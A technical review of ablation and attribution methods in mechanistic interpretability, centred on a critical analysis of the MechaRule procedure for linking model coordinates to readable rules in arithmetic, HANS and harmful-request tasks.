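$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb E_x\,\mathcal L\big(M_a(x),M(x)\big).$$

Here $M$ is the original model and $M_a$ is the model with the component fixed at $a$. No replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower average loss than $a^*$, because the loss from a random replacement is an average over constants, each of which gives a loss at least as high as $a^*$ does. Since $a^*$ also carries no information about the input, any extra loss under zero, mean or resample ablation must come from spoofing.

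Li and Janson ablated attention heads and MLP layers one at a time in GPT-2 small, on sentences that require the model to name the right person. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 33.0% of that from mean ablation and 17.7% of that from resample ablation. Apparently, the replacement itself caused most of the loss measured by the three older methods.

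The disadvantage is that the constant has to be found separately for every component and task. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps. Optimal ablation also doesn't solve the problem of the reference mix. If nine tenths of the sums have second operands that don't end in 0, the best constant for the imagined coordinate is probably close to -1. The ablation would then have little effect on those sums and disturb the rest. That is a reasonable answer to Li and Janson's question about average performance, but it doesn't treat the covered and uncovered inputs equally.

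#### Ablations as doses

Ahmad and colleagues put the replacement values on a common scale. They pair each prompt $x$ with a partner $x'$ that calls for the opposite verdict. If a neuron's activations on the two prompts are $a(x)$ and $a(x')$, a replacement value $v$ has the dose

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{a(x')-a(x)},\qquad m=\frac{a(x)+a(x')}{2}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two prompts, and -1 sets it to its value on the partner prompt. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement, 2 on its false partner and 5 on average over the data set. Zero ablation then has a dose of -2, which puts the activation well below its value on either prompt. Mean ablation has a dose of 0.5 and removes only a quarter of the difference in activation between the prompts.

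Ahmad and colleagues found that the contributions of most of the later components they tested changed roughly linearly with the dose between 1 and -1, but the response levelled off beyond -1. Two components ablated by the same method may therefore have received very different doses. MechaRule applies its threshold of 0.2 to every coordinate, however far the replacement moves it, so a coordinate may miss the threshold because its mean is close to its original values.

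### Activations that do not occur naturally

Replacing one coordinate of a vector with an ordinary value can still create an unnatural state if the other coordinates stay the same. Suppose two coordinates always rise and fall together, and a later neuron is active only when the first is low and the second is high, so it is inactive on every real input. Replacing the first coordinate with a low value from another prompt while the second is high activates the neuron, and the model may then give a wrong answer because of a pathway that plays no part in its normal arithmetic.

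Grant and colleagues prove that this kind of departure is hard to avoid. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Only boxes whose sides line up with the axes contain the result of every such swap. A mean would stay inside this disc, but it can be unnatural in other cases. For example, the imagined coordinate that equals either 2 or -1 never equals its mean.

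Departures from the natural distribution do not always matter. Grant and colleagues call them harmless when the later layers ignore them, and pernicious when they activate hidden pathways or change the model's behaviour only in some contexts. In one small constructed network, two hidden units respond to class A inputs and a third is inactive on all natural inputs. The usual experiment takes a class B input, adds the average difference between the classes and checks whether the network now answers A. It does, but for one of the two class B inputs only the third unit is active, so the test confirms the hypothesis through a pathway that class A inputs never use.

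This is a constructed example, and Grant and colleagues don't claim that published results generally have this fault. They found measurable departures in three widely used techniques, including replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, but say that this alone doesn't make the techniques invalid. They also don't have a general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones.

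*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting reward models (models that score other models' responses), checks how far interventions depart from normal activity. It fits a normal distribution to each component's activations on unmodified runs. It then flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance from the mean, which accounts for how the coordinates vary together, is above 2. If the patch also has a sizeable effect, the library labels it pernicious. A threshold of 2 is sensible for a single number, but normally distributed vectors with 100 coordinates are typically about 10 from the mean, so the threshold would have to grow with the number of coordinates. A large effect also doesn't prove that the pathway is spurious.

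*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares changed activations in Gemma 3 with the natural variation across 3,000 trials. The changed vectors had cosine similarities above 0.99 with the originals and lengths within about 10% of them, which the paper treats as within the natural range. This suggests that the changes did not cause large disturbances. The same check would be weak for MechaRule, because changing one coordinate among thousands usually has little effect on the whole vector's direction or length.

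For arithmetic in Qwen2-7B, Sovrano and colleagues also tried a more cautious replacement. Their main runs replace each coordinate with its positional mean, estimated from 256 prompts. The alternative uses the observed value closest to that mean, which they call a donor value. With donor values, the number of agonists with an extracted rule fell from 135 to 50. The share of those rules with an MCC of at least 0.70, when fitted and scored on all eligible data, rose slightly, from 30.4% to 38.0%. With either replacement, every sum the model had originally solved was flipped by at least one coordinate.

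The use of averages therefore does not fully explain why some sums depend on a single coordinate, but the list of such coordinates is clearly sensitive to the replacement. It is hard to say why the list shrank, because the donor version also used one mean for the whole data set instead of a separate mean for each position. Each donor value is realistic on its own, but the model may never produce it in combination with the rest of the vector.

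### At which tokens to intervene

In its arithmetic and harmful-request experiments, MechaRule processes the prompt normally and ablates coordinates only while the model generates its output. These experiments therefore test whether a coordinate matters for producing the answer once the model has processed the prompt. Ablating a coordinate that helps to recognise "30" as a round number while the model processes the operand could have no effect here, even if that coordinate is essential.

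A model predicts the first token of its answer at the equals sign, which is part of the prompt, so ablation that begins only after the model has processed the whole prompt can't change that token. If the model writes 177 digit by digit, ablation could change only the two 7s. It could change only what follows the number if the model writes 177 as one token. Anyone repeating the experiment should check whether the code ablates at the equals sign.

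The choice of tokens at which to ablate made a large difference on HANS, which tests whether a model can judge if one sentence follows from another without relying on superficial cues. For example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" mentions the same people as "The lawyer was thanked by the judge" but does not follow from it. When Sovrano and colleagues ablated coordinates only during output, they found no reliable agonists. When they ablated coordinates throughout the input and output, they found 29 agonists with extracted rules in Qwen2-7B and 26 in Qwen2-1.5B. For 100.0% and 99.7% of the initially correct answers, respectively, ablating at least one of these agonists on its own flipped the answer.

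Sovrano and colleagues suggest that the model's decision on HANS depends on how it processes the input. That is plausible, but the answer is also a short label, so the model generates little after reading the prompt, which may explain part of the earlier failure. Ablating at every token gives less specific evidence, because it shows only that the coordinate matters somewhere between the first word and the answer. Further experiments would have to find where.

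### How much circuit scores depend on the method

Researchers who study whole circuits ran into these problems before MechaRule. To test a circuit, they usually ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains, called the circuit's faithfulness. Miller and colleagues re-examined one of the best-known circuits, which is supposed to explain how GPT-2 completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". In the original test, the circuit preserved 87% of the difference between the logits of the two names.

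That test used mean ablation on whole components at particular token positions. Ablating connections instead raised the score substantially, to a median well over 100% at particular token positions. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at all token positions lowered them further. Some combinations scored below 0%, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name. Miller and colleagues argue that researchers who had started with a different method might have found a different circuit, and so inferred a different algorithm.

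The score even depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the percentages are calculated. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.5. Averaging the logit differences first gives 1.75 for the circuit and 2.05 for the full model, a score of 85%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average to about 288%. Prompts on which the full model barely prefers the right name can have very high percentages, and Miller and colleagues found individual scores in the tens of thousands. The original score of 87% describes the circuit's average performance, and many individual prompts had scores that were not close to it.

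Results in newer models are also sensitive to the choice of intervention. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests circuits by giving every connection outside the circuit its activation from an altered prompt. When the tests used mean activations instead, circuits for completing Python documentation in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits did slightly better on the range of inputs from which they had been extracted than on other inputs. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation and in none under mean ablation, and it vanished under zero ablation. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations and not from real specialisation. An apparent match between a rule and a component could also come from the resampled activations.

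Some results hold across different ablation methods. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts whose worked examples give sums that are one too high, so a model following the pattern has to add 1 to the true answer. Ablating a set of attention heads reduced the model's accuracy on these shifted sums to 0% and raised its accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%, whether the method was zero ablation, mean ablation or a replacement tailored to each prompt. The attribution of the extra 1 to those heads is much more secure because the three methods agree and because the ablated model went back to correct addition instead of producing nonsense.

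## Searching for the components that matter

The most direct way to find the coordinates that matter is to ablate each one and count the flips. Qwen2-1.5B has 28 layers, and each MLP layer adds 1,536 numbers to the residual stream, so there are 43,008 write coordinates to test. Testing each on 64 covered and 64 uncovered inputs takes about 5.5 million model runs for one splitter rule and one direction of change. MechaRule would have to repeat this for each of its five arithmetic splitter rules, in both directions. The numbers are far larger when units are counted separately at every token. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion hidden neurons this way for Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt.

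MechaRule reduces the computation needed for the search by shortlisting coordinates with a gradient-based estimate of each one's effect. It also ablates coordinates in groups, so a single ablation can rule out hundreds of them.

It also uses few test inputs. Sovrano and colleagues represent each prompt by the model's final internal state at the last token, compress that state to 32 numbers, and pick prompts that lie far apart. This small set covers many kinds of sum but isn't a random sample, so a flip rate of 0.3 on it may not mean that the ablation flips 30% of all sums.

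### Estimating effects from gradients

The shortlist comes from edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). It builds on attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in *Attribution Patching* as a fast approximation to copying activations from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another.

Suppose a coordinate equals 2 on "147 + 30 =" and -1 on "147 + 31 =". Copying the second value into the first run changes the coordinate by -3. If the log-probability of the correct answer rises by 0.4 for each unit of the coordinate, the copy should change it by about -3 × 0.4 = -1.2. In general, if the coordinate has the value $a$ on the original prompt and $a'$ on its partner, and $L$ is the quantity of interest, the estimate is

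$$\hat e=(a'-a)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}.$$

One run on each prompt and one backward pass, which calculates all the slopes, are enough to score every coordinate in the model.

The estimate fails if the slope at the starting point is unrepresentative. Perhaps a later layer only registers whether the coordinate is above 1. At 2 the slope is then zero, so the estimated effect is zero, although changing the coordinate to -1 removes the signal completely. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, deal with this by averaging the slope over several blends of the two prompts. Let $z$ and $z'$ be the vectors that represent the tokens of the original prompt and its partner. For a single component, the score becomes

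$$\hat e_{\mathrm{IG}}=(a'-a)\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\big(z'+\tfrac km(z-z')\big)}{\partial a}.$$

Hanna and colleagues use $m=5$. The coordinate passes 1 somewhere between the two prompts, and a blend close to that point gives a nonzero slope. On several tasks in GPT-2 small, the circuits they found with this score preserved the model's behaviour better than those found with the single slope. Circuits based on measured effects sometimes did better than both.

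The approximation can be poor. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the single-slope scores of connections accounted for only 27% of the variance in their measured effects. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and Khakzar (2025) tested GPT-2 Large on the task of naming the right person and found a correlation of 0.006 between the single-slope scores and the measured effects for MLP outputs. Their method, which replaces the slopes with coefficients from a different backward calculation, reached 0.956 with about the same amount of computation. These results don't cover EAP-IG, which may well be more accurate.

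Averaging slopes doesn't necessarily help when two large effects nearly cancel. A component can affect the answer both directly and through later layers. If the direct effect is 5.0 and the indirect effect is -4.8, the total is 0.2, but overestimating the size of the indirect effect by about 4% makes the estimated total zero. Kramár and colleagues found hidden neurons that the single-slope method had ranked far too low, apparently for this reason. To break up the cancellation, they recalculate the scores with each layer's contribution to the gradient removed in turn, then average the absolute values.

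Ablation will reveal a shortlisted coordinate that does nothing, but no later stage will find one that matters if the shortlist leaves it out. Kramár and colleagues therefore suggest replacing random subsets of the low-ranked components and using the results to put an upper limit on the effect of any component the ranking missed. Sovrano and colleagues don't report such a check, although they do vary the length of the shortlist.

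*Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that all the common versions of edge attribution patching also need a suitable partner for each prompt. MechaRule pairs up to 128 covered inputs with the uncovered inputs whose internal states are most similar. The partner of "147 + 30 =" might be "151 + 38 =". These prompts differ in much more than whether the second operand ends in 0, so a high score could reflect any of those differences.

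*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes the main alternative, ACDC. It goes through a model's connections, replaces the activation each one carries, and removes the connection if the output changes by less than a threshold. ACDC measures effects instead of estimating them, but needs a separate run for each connection it tries. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares circuits of equal size in models with more than 160 million parameters. ACDC's circuits recovered 79–99% of the full model's accuracy and EAP-IG's only 2–15%, possibly because EAP-IG's highest-scoring connections don't always form a working path. This gap matters less for MechaRule, which needs a list of candidates, not a working circuit. Sovrano and colleagues say that ACDC could replace EAP-IG, but they didn't compare the two.

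### Ablating coordinates in groups

The search itself, contrastive hierarchical ablation, treats each layer separately.

1. Ablate all the layer's shortlisted coordinates together and measure the flip rates on covered and uncovered inputs.
2. Calculate an upper confidence limit for each rate, and take the larger of the two as the upper bound on the group's strength.
3. If this bound is below 0.2, drop the whole group.
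4. If it is 0.2 or more and the group has only one member, keep that coordinate as an agonist.
5. If it is 0.2 or more and the group has several members, split the group in two and test each part in the same way.

The first split separates coordinates with positive attribution scores from those with negative ones. Later splits divide the group in half.

The confidence limit is the largest flip rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result. If $f$ of 64 inputs flip, it is the rate $u$ at which so few flips would have a probability of only 2.5%:

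$$\Pr[\mathrm{Binomial}(64,u)\le f]=0.025 .$$

The limit is 0.06 with no flips, just under 0.2 with six, and 0.21 with seven. So when a test uses all 64 inputs in each set, the search drops a group only if it flips at most six covered and at most six uncovered inputs.

Take an invented layer with eight coordinates, in which only coordinate 3 has a large effect:

| Coordinates ablated | Covered inputs flipped | Uncovered inputs flipped | Upper bound | Next step |
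|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 42 of 64 | 9 of 64 | 0.77 | split |
| 1 to 4 | 41 | 7 | 0.76 | split |
| 5 to 8 | 5 | 4 | 0.17 | drop |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.13 | drop |
| 3 and 4 | 41 | 6 | 0.76 | split |
| 3 | 40 | 6 | 0.74 | keep |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.11 | drop |

This takes seven tests instead of eight, which is a small saving. The saving grows with the number of coordinates, because doubling them adds only two tests. Finding a single agonist among 1,536 coordinates takes about 23 tests, and ruling out a layer in which no coordinate matters takes one.

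Kramár and colleagues had already tried searching through nested groups, assuming that a group's effect is roughly the sum of its members' effects. Sovrano and colleagues don't assume this, and their results show why. They ablated 475 coordinates together in layer 4 of Qwen2-7B (counting from zero), on sums that the model had got right. The model then got 1% of the covered sums right and none of the uncovered ones. When they ablated just one of these coordinates, the model got 3% of the covered sums and 0% of the uncovered ones right, so that coordinate accounted for nearly the whole effect.

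They call this pattern overtopping. A few strong coordinates dominate a group and flip many of the same inputs. In layer 26, one coordinate flipped 46% of the uncovered inputs and another flipped 57%, while the group of 860 that contained both flipped only 61%. The individual rates add up to more than 100%, so some inputs must have flipped under both ablations. Overtopping makes it hard to infer individual effects from a group's effect, but it helps this search because a strong coordinate can still be detected in a large group.

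### When a group hides its members

Sovrano and colleagues prove that the search finds every agonist if three assumptions hold. Let $H$ be the set of true agonists, $\tau$ the threshold and $E(A)$ the true strength of group $A$.

1. Every test uses the same direction of change and the same definitions of the flip rates.
2. Every group in the tree of possible splits that contains an agonist has a strength of at least the threshold: if $A\cap H\ne\varnothing$, then $E(A)\ge\tau$.
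3. For each group $A$ that the search tests, the probability that $E(A)$ is above its calculated upper bound is at most $\alpha_A$, and these probabilities add up to no more than $\alpha_{\mathrm{tot}}$ over the whole tree.

With probability at least $1-\alpha_{\mathrm{tot}}$, the search then never drops a group that contains an agonist. By the third assumption, the probability that at least one upper bound is too low is at most $\alpha_{\mathrm{tot}}$. If none is too low, a group containing an agonist has an upper bound of at least $E(A)$, which is at least $\tau$ by the second assumption, so the search keeps and splits the group. This is true at every level, down to the agonist itself.

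The search relies mainly on the second assumption, which a transformer's design does not guarantee. Suppose the correct answer leads by 1 logit on all 64 covered sums. Ablating coordinate 3 alone reduces the lead by 2, so every sum comes out wrong. Coordinate 4 favours a wrong answer, and ablating it alone increases the lead by 2. Ablating both together leaves the lead at 1, so no answer changes. The upper bound for the pair is 0.06, so the search drops the pair without testing coordinate 3, which has the highest possible strength. Testing more sums would not help, because the pair's true strength is zero.

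The first split may separate many such pairs, because coordinates with opposite effects should have attribution scores with opposite signs. But the search tests the whole layer before that split, and the scores can have the wrong sign.

The assumption is more plausible when the search is for ablations that turn right answers into wrong ones. Ablating a large group is likely to damage the model's arithmetic whichever coordinates are in it, so the group passes the threshold and the search continues. The same damage is a problem when the search is for ablations that turn wrong answers into right ones. Ablating one coordinate alone might correct 30% of the wrong answers. But if the search begins by ablating the whole layer, the model may be too badly damaged to get any of those sums right, and the search would drop the layer after one test.

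#### A looser confidence rule

The experiments don't satisfy the third assumption either. Sovrano and colleagues allow a 5% error for every group and reuse the same inputs throughout, so the total allowed error grows with each test. An agonist in a layer of 1,536 coordinates has to pass about 12 tests, one for each group that contains it. The risk of losing a strong agonist at each test is tiny, but one close to the threshold could be lost by chance.

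They tried dividing the error allowance over the whole tree, as the theorem requires, and found that the search could then rule out too few groups. The full tree for 1,536 coordinates contains 3,071 groups. If each gets an equal share of a 5% allowance, then with 64 inputs per set, the upper bound for a group with no flips is already 0.17, and a single flip raises it above 0.2. The search could therefore drop only groups that changed nothing. The reported runs are better understood as a heuristic search than as an application of the theorem.

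MechaRule also uses the upper bound to decide which single coordinates to keep. The coordinate mentioned earlier flipped only 2% of covered and 11% of uncovered inputs, but it stays on the list because its bound is 0.21. A coordinate with a true flip rate of 5% on both sets would reach seven flips in at least one of them about 8% of the time.

### Comparison with exhaustive ablation

To find out how many agonists the group search misses, Sovrano and colleagues ablated every shortlisted coordinate individually for one splitter rule in each setting. They completed this for arithmetic in all three models and for harmful requests in the two Qwen2 models. Exhaustive ablation found 1,198 agonists. The group search found 791 of these (66%), including 129 of the 133 in the strongest tier (97%), using 2.14% as many ablations.

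The overall figures combine results that differ greatly by direction, so the counts below add up the paper's rows for each direction separately. The middle column is for ablations that break the behaviour, by turning a right answer wrong or stopping a harmful completion, and the last column is for ablations that produce it.

| Strength of the agonist | Found when ablation breaks the behaviour | Found when ablation produces the behaviour |
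|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 436 of 632 (69%) | 11 of 159 (7%) |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 209 of 219 (95%) | 6 of 55 (11%) |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 121 of 121 (100%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| All | 766 of 972 (79%) | 25 of 226 (11%) |

The search found every agonist in the strongest tier and nearly all in the middle tier when ablation breaks the behaviour, but it missed about nine in ten when ablation produces the behaviour. Sovrano and colleagues attribute these misses to weak group effects, and conclude that overtopping holds for particular tasks and directions rather than in general.

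The test counts support the same conclusion. The searches ran 0.04% to 10.27% of the tests that exhaustive ablation would require, and the lowest figure comes from a search that found none of eight agonists for harmful requests in Qwen2-7B. That model has 28 layers of 3,584 write coordinates, about 100,000 in all, so 0.04% is roughly 40 tests. Testing each layer once takes 28 of them, so the search must have dropped most layers immediately, as one would expect if ablating a whole layer hides the effects of its members. A low test count can therefore mean that the search stopped early.

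It is also unclear what the lowest tier contains. MechaRule lists 120 agonists for harmful requests in Qwen2-7B, and all 120 appear in the tiers, none of which extends below 0.2. That run may have kept no coordinate with a measured strength below 0.2. Alternatively, the tiers may be based on the upper bound, in which case the lowest tier would consist of coordinates that flipped only about 11–19% of the inputs. Because two thirds of the agonists from exhaustive ablation are in that tier, the 66% overall recall would then reflect borderline coordinates more than important ones, and the results for the upper two tiers would be more informative.

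The comparison leaves out GPT-J on harmful requests, the setting that accounts for 945 of MechaRule's 1,749 agonists. It also uses the same inputs and replacement values for both searches, so it can't reveal a mistake they share, such as missing two coordinates that compensate for each other.

### What the shortlist leaves out

Both searches also start from the same shortlist, so a coordinate that EAP-IG has removed counts as neither found nor missed. This does not affect the results for arithmetic in Qwen2-1.5B. Sovrano and colleagues limited the list to 100,000 elements and report that it retained 43,008 write coordinates, which is all that the model has. In that setting, EAP-IG only decided the first split in each layer, and the exhaustive search covered every write coordinate.

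If the same limit applied to the larger models, the list would leave out a small share of their write coordinates. Qwen2-7B has 100,352, so the list would omit at least 352. GPT-J has 114,688 (28 layers of 4,096), so it would omit at least 14,688. Both numbers would be higher if attention heads took up some of the places on the list.

A further test on Qwen2-1.5B gives some idea of how well EAP-IG would work as a real filter. With limits of 25,000, 43,000 and 80,000, MechaRule found 24, 37 and 34 agonists with an extracted rule. The two higher limits should admit nearly the same coordinates, so the difference between 37 and 34 is probably noise. The lowest limit keeps at most 58% of the coordinates. A random selection of that size would keep about 21 of the 37 agonists on average, and EAP-IG kept 24. These are small numbers from one model, but they offer little support for calling EAP-IG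 a high-recall filter, as Sovrano and colleagues do, since the recall in their experiments comes mostly from the length of the list.

Attribution and ablation rank the coordinates very differently. For arithmetic in Qwen2-7B, 37 of the 50 coordinates with the highest attribution scores are in layer 27, the last layer, and none are in layers 3 and 4. Of the 50 with the strongest effects under ablation, 42 are in layers 3 and 4, and only four are in layers 26 and 27. A researcher who kept only the top 50 coordinates by attribution would have missed most of the strongest agonists.

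Sovrano and colleagues suggest that attribution favours components close to the output, which change the scores of possible answers directly, while ablation detects whatever the answer depends on, however early. This is reasonable, but the two methods also measure different changes. Attribution estimates what happens when a coordinate takes the value it has on a similar prompt, while MechaRule's ablation sets it to an average over 256 prompts. If a coordinate has nearly the same value on both prompts in a pair, $a'-a$ is close to zero and so is the coordinate's score, but ablating it could still have a large effect if that value is far from the average. Coordinates that matter for every kind of answer but do not distinguish covered from uncovered inputs would be especially likely to get low scores.

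The linear approximation may also be worse in early layers. In GPT-2 small, Nanda found that attribution patching gave good estimates for most layers' outputs but bad ones for the first MLP layer. One reason he gives is that the model rescales the residual stream before each layer, so the effect of a change depends on its size relative to the rest of the stream. The stream contains little else in early layers, so a change there is relatively larger and harder to approximate with a straight line. Nanda's result is for whole layers, and changing a single coordinate is usually a much smaller disturbance, so his explanation may account for only part of the difference.

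Attribution can still be useful in other settings. Kramár and colleagues compared it with several alternatives, including their own group search, in models with up to 12 billion parameters, and it found the most important components with the least compute. But they scored hidden neurons and parts of attention heads, and they checked the scores against the same replacement that the gradients approximate. MechaRule uses one replacement to score write coordinates and another to ablate them. Running exhaustive ablation on Qwen2-7B with values copied from the paired prompts would show how much of the disagreement comes from using different replacements.

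## Attaching a rule to a component and checking the match

The search gives MechaRule a list of agonists and two flip rates for each. If ablating an agonist flips 40 of the 64 sums covered by the splitter rule, that rule can't distinguish those 40 from the 24 that stayed right, because it covers them all. In the last stage, Sovrano and colleagues therefore fit a new rule for each agonist to predict which inputs its ablation flips.

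### From flips to a rule

For an agonist $j$, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Take the inputs that had the same outcome $b$ before ablation, such as all the sums the model got right.
2. Ablate $j$ on each of these inputs and record whether the outcome changed:

$$y^{(j)}(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } B_{\{j\}}(x)\neq b,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

3. Set some inputs aside for testing, drawing them from clusters with similar predicate values so that the test portion contains many kinds of input.
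4. Run RuleSHAP on the remaining inputs, with the flip labels in place of the success labels, and join clauses with OR as long as the MCC rises.
5. Use the resulting rule to predict flips in the test portion, and calculate the MCC.

The predicates are the same as in the first stage and can describe either the prompt or the model's original answer. The fitting does not use the splitter rule, so an agonist that the search found by comparing round and non-round second operands may end up with an anchored rule about the size of the result.

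Some agonists get no rule. If ablating a coordinate flips every sum, there are no unflipped sums for a rule to separate from the flipped ones, and a rule that always predicts a flip has an MCC of 0. Other coordinates may flip inputs in a pattern that the vocabulary can't express. Sovrano and colleagues still report these coordinates as causally important, but without a readable trigger under the current vocabulary.

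In the main counts, a rule passes if its MCC is at least 0.70 and it covers at least 0.5% of the data set. An MCC of 0.70 allows many errors. Suppose ablation flips 200 of 1,000 sums, and the rule predicts 195 flips, of which 150 happen. The rule misses a quarter of the flips, and nearly a quarter of the flips it predicts don't happen, but its MCC is just over 0.70.

### What an anchored rule describes

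An anchored rule predicts the effect of an intervention. It does not necessarily describe when the model succeeds or what the coordinate encodes, and a hypothetical example shows how all three can differ.

Suppose a model gets a sum right exactly when there is no carry out of the units column. When there is no carry, the correct answer leads by 4 logits if the second operand ends in 0 and by 1 logit otherwise. One write coordinate equals 3 when the result is 200 or more and 1 otherwise, and each unit adds 1 logit to the lead. Ablation fixes this coordinate at its mean over the reference prompts, which is 1.2 because a tenth of those prompts have results of 200 or more.

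| Prompt | Coordinate before ablation | Lead before | Lead after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 30 = | 1 | 4 | 4.2 | stays right |
| 147 + 31 = | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | stays right |
| 212 + 60 = | 3 | 4 | 2.2 | stays right |
| 212 + 65 = | 3 | 1 | -0.8 | turns wrong |

The surrogate rule for this model is "no carry out of the units column". The coordinate encodes whether the result is at least 200. The anchored rule, which applies to sums the model originally got right, is "the result is at least 200 AND the second operand does not end in 0".

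The anchored rule is perfectly accurate, but it does not describe the coordinate alone. The coordinate has the same value on "212 + 60 =" and "212 + 65 =", so it does not register whether the second operand is round. The rule refers to round numbers because other components give sums with a round second operand a larger lead. If further training cut that lead from 4 logits to 1, the anchored rule would become "the result is at least 200", even though the coordinate had not changed.

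*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a 2025 position paper on statistical errors in the field, lists this kind of mistake, measuring one quantity and making a claim about another, among four ways explanations fail. Its example is taking a successful probe for a concept as evidence that the network computes that concept. Reading an anchored rule as the content of a coordinate is the same mistake, made with an ablation instead of a probe.

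### Held-out and all-data scores

MechaRule's six runs, covering three models on each of two tasks, produced 1,749 agonists. When Sovrano and colleagues fitted rules on one portion of the inputs and scored them on the rest, 399 agonists (23%) had a rule that passed. When they chose and scored the rules on all the inputs, 1,210 (69%) had one that passed.

The all-data score measures how well a rule summarises flips already recorded. RuleSHAP picks the best-fitting clauses from very many candidates, so part of the fit may come from peculiarities of the inputs used to choose them. The held-out score measures whether the rule predicts flips on inputs that had no influence on it. The anchoring claim is about prediction, so the held-out count, 399, is more relevant.

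Some of the gap between the two counts may come from small samples. Before any ablation, harmful requests succeeded on only 9.0% of prompts in Qwen2-7B, 6.2% in Qwen2-1.5B and 2.5% in GPT-J, so an ablation had few harmful completions to stop, and the test portion contained even fewer. In a test portion of 40 inputs with four flips, for example, a rule that finds three of the flips and raises one false alarm has an MCC of 0.72 and passes. If it missed one more flip, its MCC would fall to 0.54 and it would fail. With so few flips, a sound rule can fail because of a single input, and a poor one can pass.

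The held-out test is also fairly lenient for arithmetic. The data set contains every pair of operands up to 299, so a test sum such as "147 + 31 =" usually has close neighbours among the sums used for fitting. Passing shows that a rule works for sums close to those it was fitted to, but not that it would work for operands above 299 or for sums written in words.

Across the five runs other than Qwen2-7B arithmetic, 1,169 agonists have a rule that passes on all inputs, and 285 have one that passes on held-out inputs. One would expect the all-input count to be higher, because that test scores each rule on the same inputs used to choose it. Qwen2-7B arithmetic has the opposite pattern. Of its 135 agonists, only 41 have a rule that passes on all inputs, while 114 have one that passes on held-out inputs.

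It isn't clear what causes the reversal. Flips may have been more common in the test portion than in the full data, which would matter because the MCC depends on how common they are. A rule that catches 90% of flips and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other inputs has an MCC of 0.85 if half the inputs flip, but only 0.64 if one in twenty does. The same rule could therefore pass on one set of inputs and fail on the other, even if it recognises flips equally well in both. The two counts may also involve different rules, since RuleSHAP fits a new one when it has all the data.

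The 114 passes are also not independent. Many strong agonists in this model flip the same sums, so their labels are similar and their rules are likely to pass or fail together. An unusual test portion could move dozens of these rules across the threshold at once. This affects any overall assessment of MechaRule, because Qwen2-7B arithmetic accounts for 29% of the rules that pass on held-out inputs but only 3% of those that pass on all inputs.

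The two scores gave more similar results on HANS, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. Of Qwen2-7B's 29 agonists with an extracted rule, 23 passed on each score. Of Qwen2-1.5B's 26, 24 passed on held-out inputs and 25 on all inputs.

Stronger agonists may also have better rules. For arithmetic in Qwen2-1.5B, raising the strength threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 reduced the number of agonists with an extracted rule from 37 to 15, but ten passed on all inputs at every setting. Apparently most of the weaker agonists had poor rules, perhaps because some were borderline coordinates whose few flips followed no pattern. Even among the ten, only one rule reached an MCC of 0.80 and none reached 0.85.

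### What the splitter rule contributes

Sovrano and colleagues suppose that narrow rules correspond to small sets of components. If so, a splitter unrelated to any heuristic should expose few selective coordinates. They compared the normal procedure with three controls and counted the agonists whose rule had an MCC of at least 0.70.

| How the inputs were divided | How test inputs were sampled | Pass on held-out inputs | Pass on all inputs |
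|---|---|---|---|
| Learned splitter rules | For diversity | 399 | 1,210 |
| Clusters of internal states, with no rule | For diversity | 342 | 1,087 |
| Learned splitter rules | At random | 258 | 866 |
| False splitter rules | For diversity | 124 | 142 |

Shuffling the success labels before extracting the rules produced false splitter rules. These rules still divide inputs by readable predicates, but they have no real connection with when the model succeeds.

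The learned rules produced the most passes on both scores, but only modestly more than clustering. Removing the rule reduced the 399 held-out passes by 57 (14%), while sampling the test inputs at random reduced them by 141 (35%). Choosing a varied set of inputs for measuring flips therefore mattered more than having a rule to divide them.

Another version of the paper reports significance tests on counts at five higher thresholds. The learned rules did significantly better than the false rules (p = 0.013) and random sampling (p = 0.010), but not significantly better than clustering (p = 0.242). These p-values are probably too small, because the tests use counts at several thresholds from each run. An agonist that passes at 0.95 also passes at 0.80, so those counts are not independent.

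The totals depend on both how many agonists the search finds and how good their rules are. Dividing the held-out passes by the number of agonists with an extracted rule separates the two. With learned splitter rules, 399 of 1,486 pass (27%), and with clusters, 342 of 1,211 (28%). With false splitter rules, 124 of 242 pass (51%). The search finds far fewer agonists with a false splitter, but their rules are no worse by this measure.

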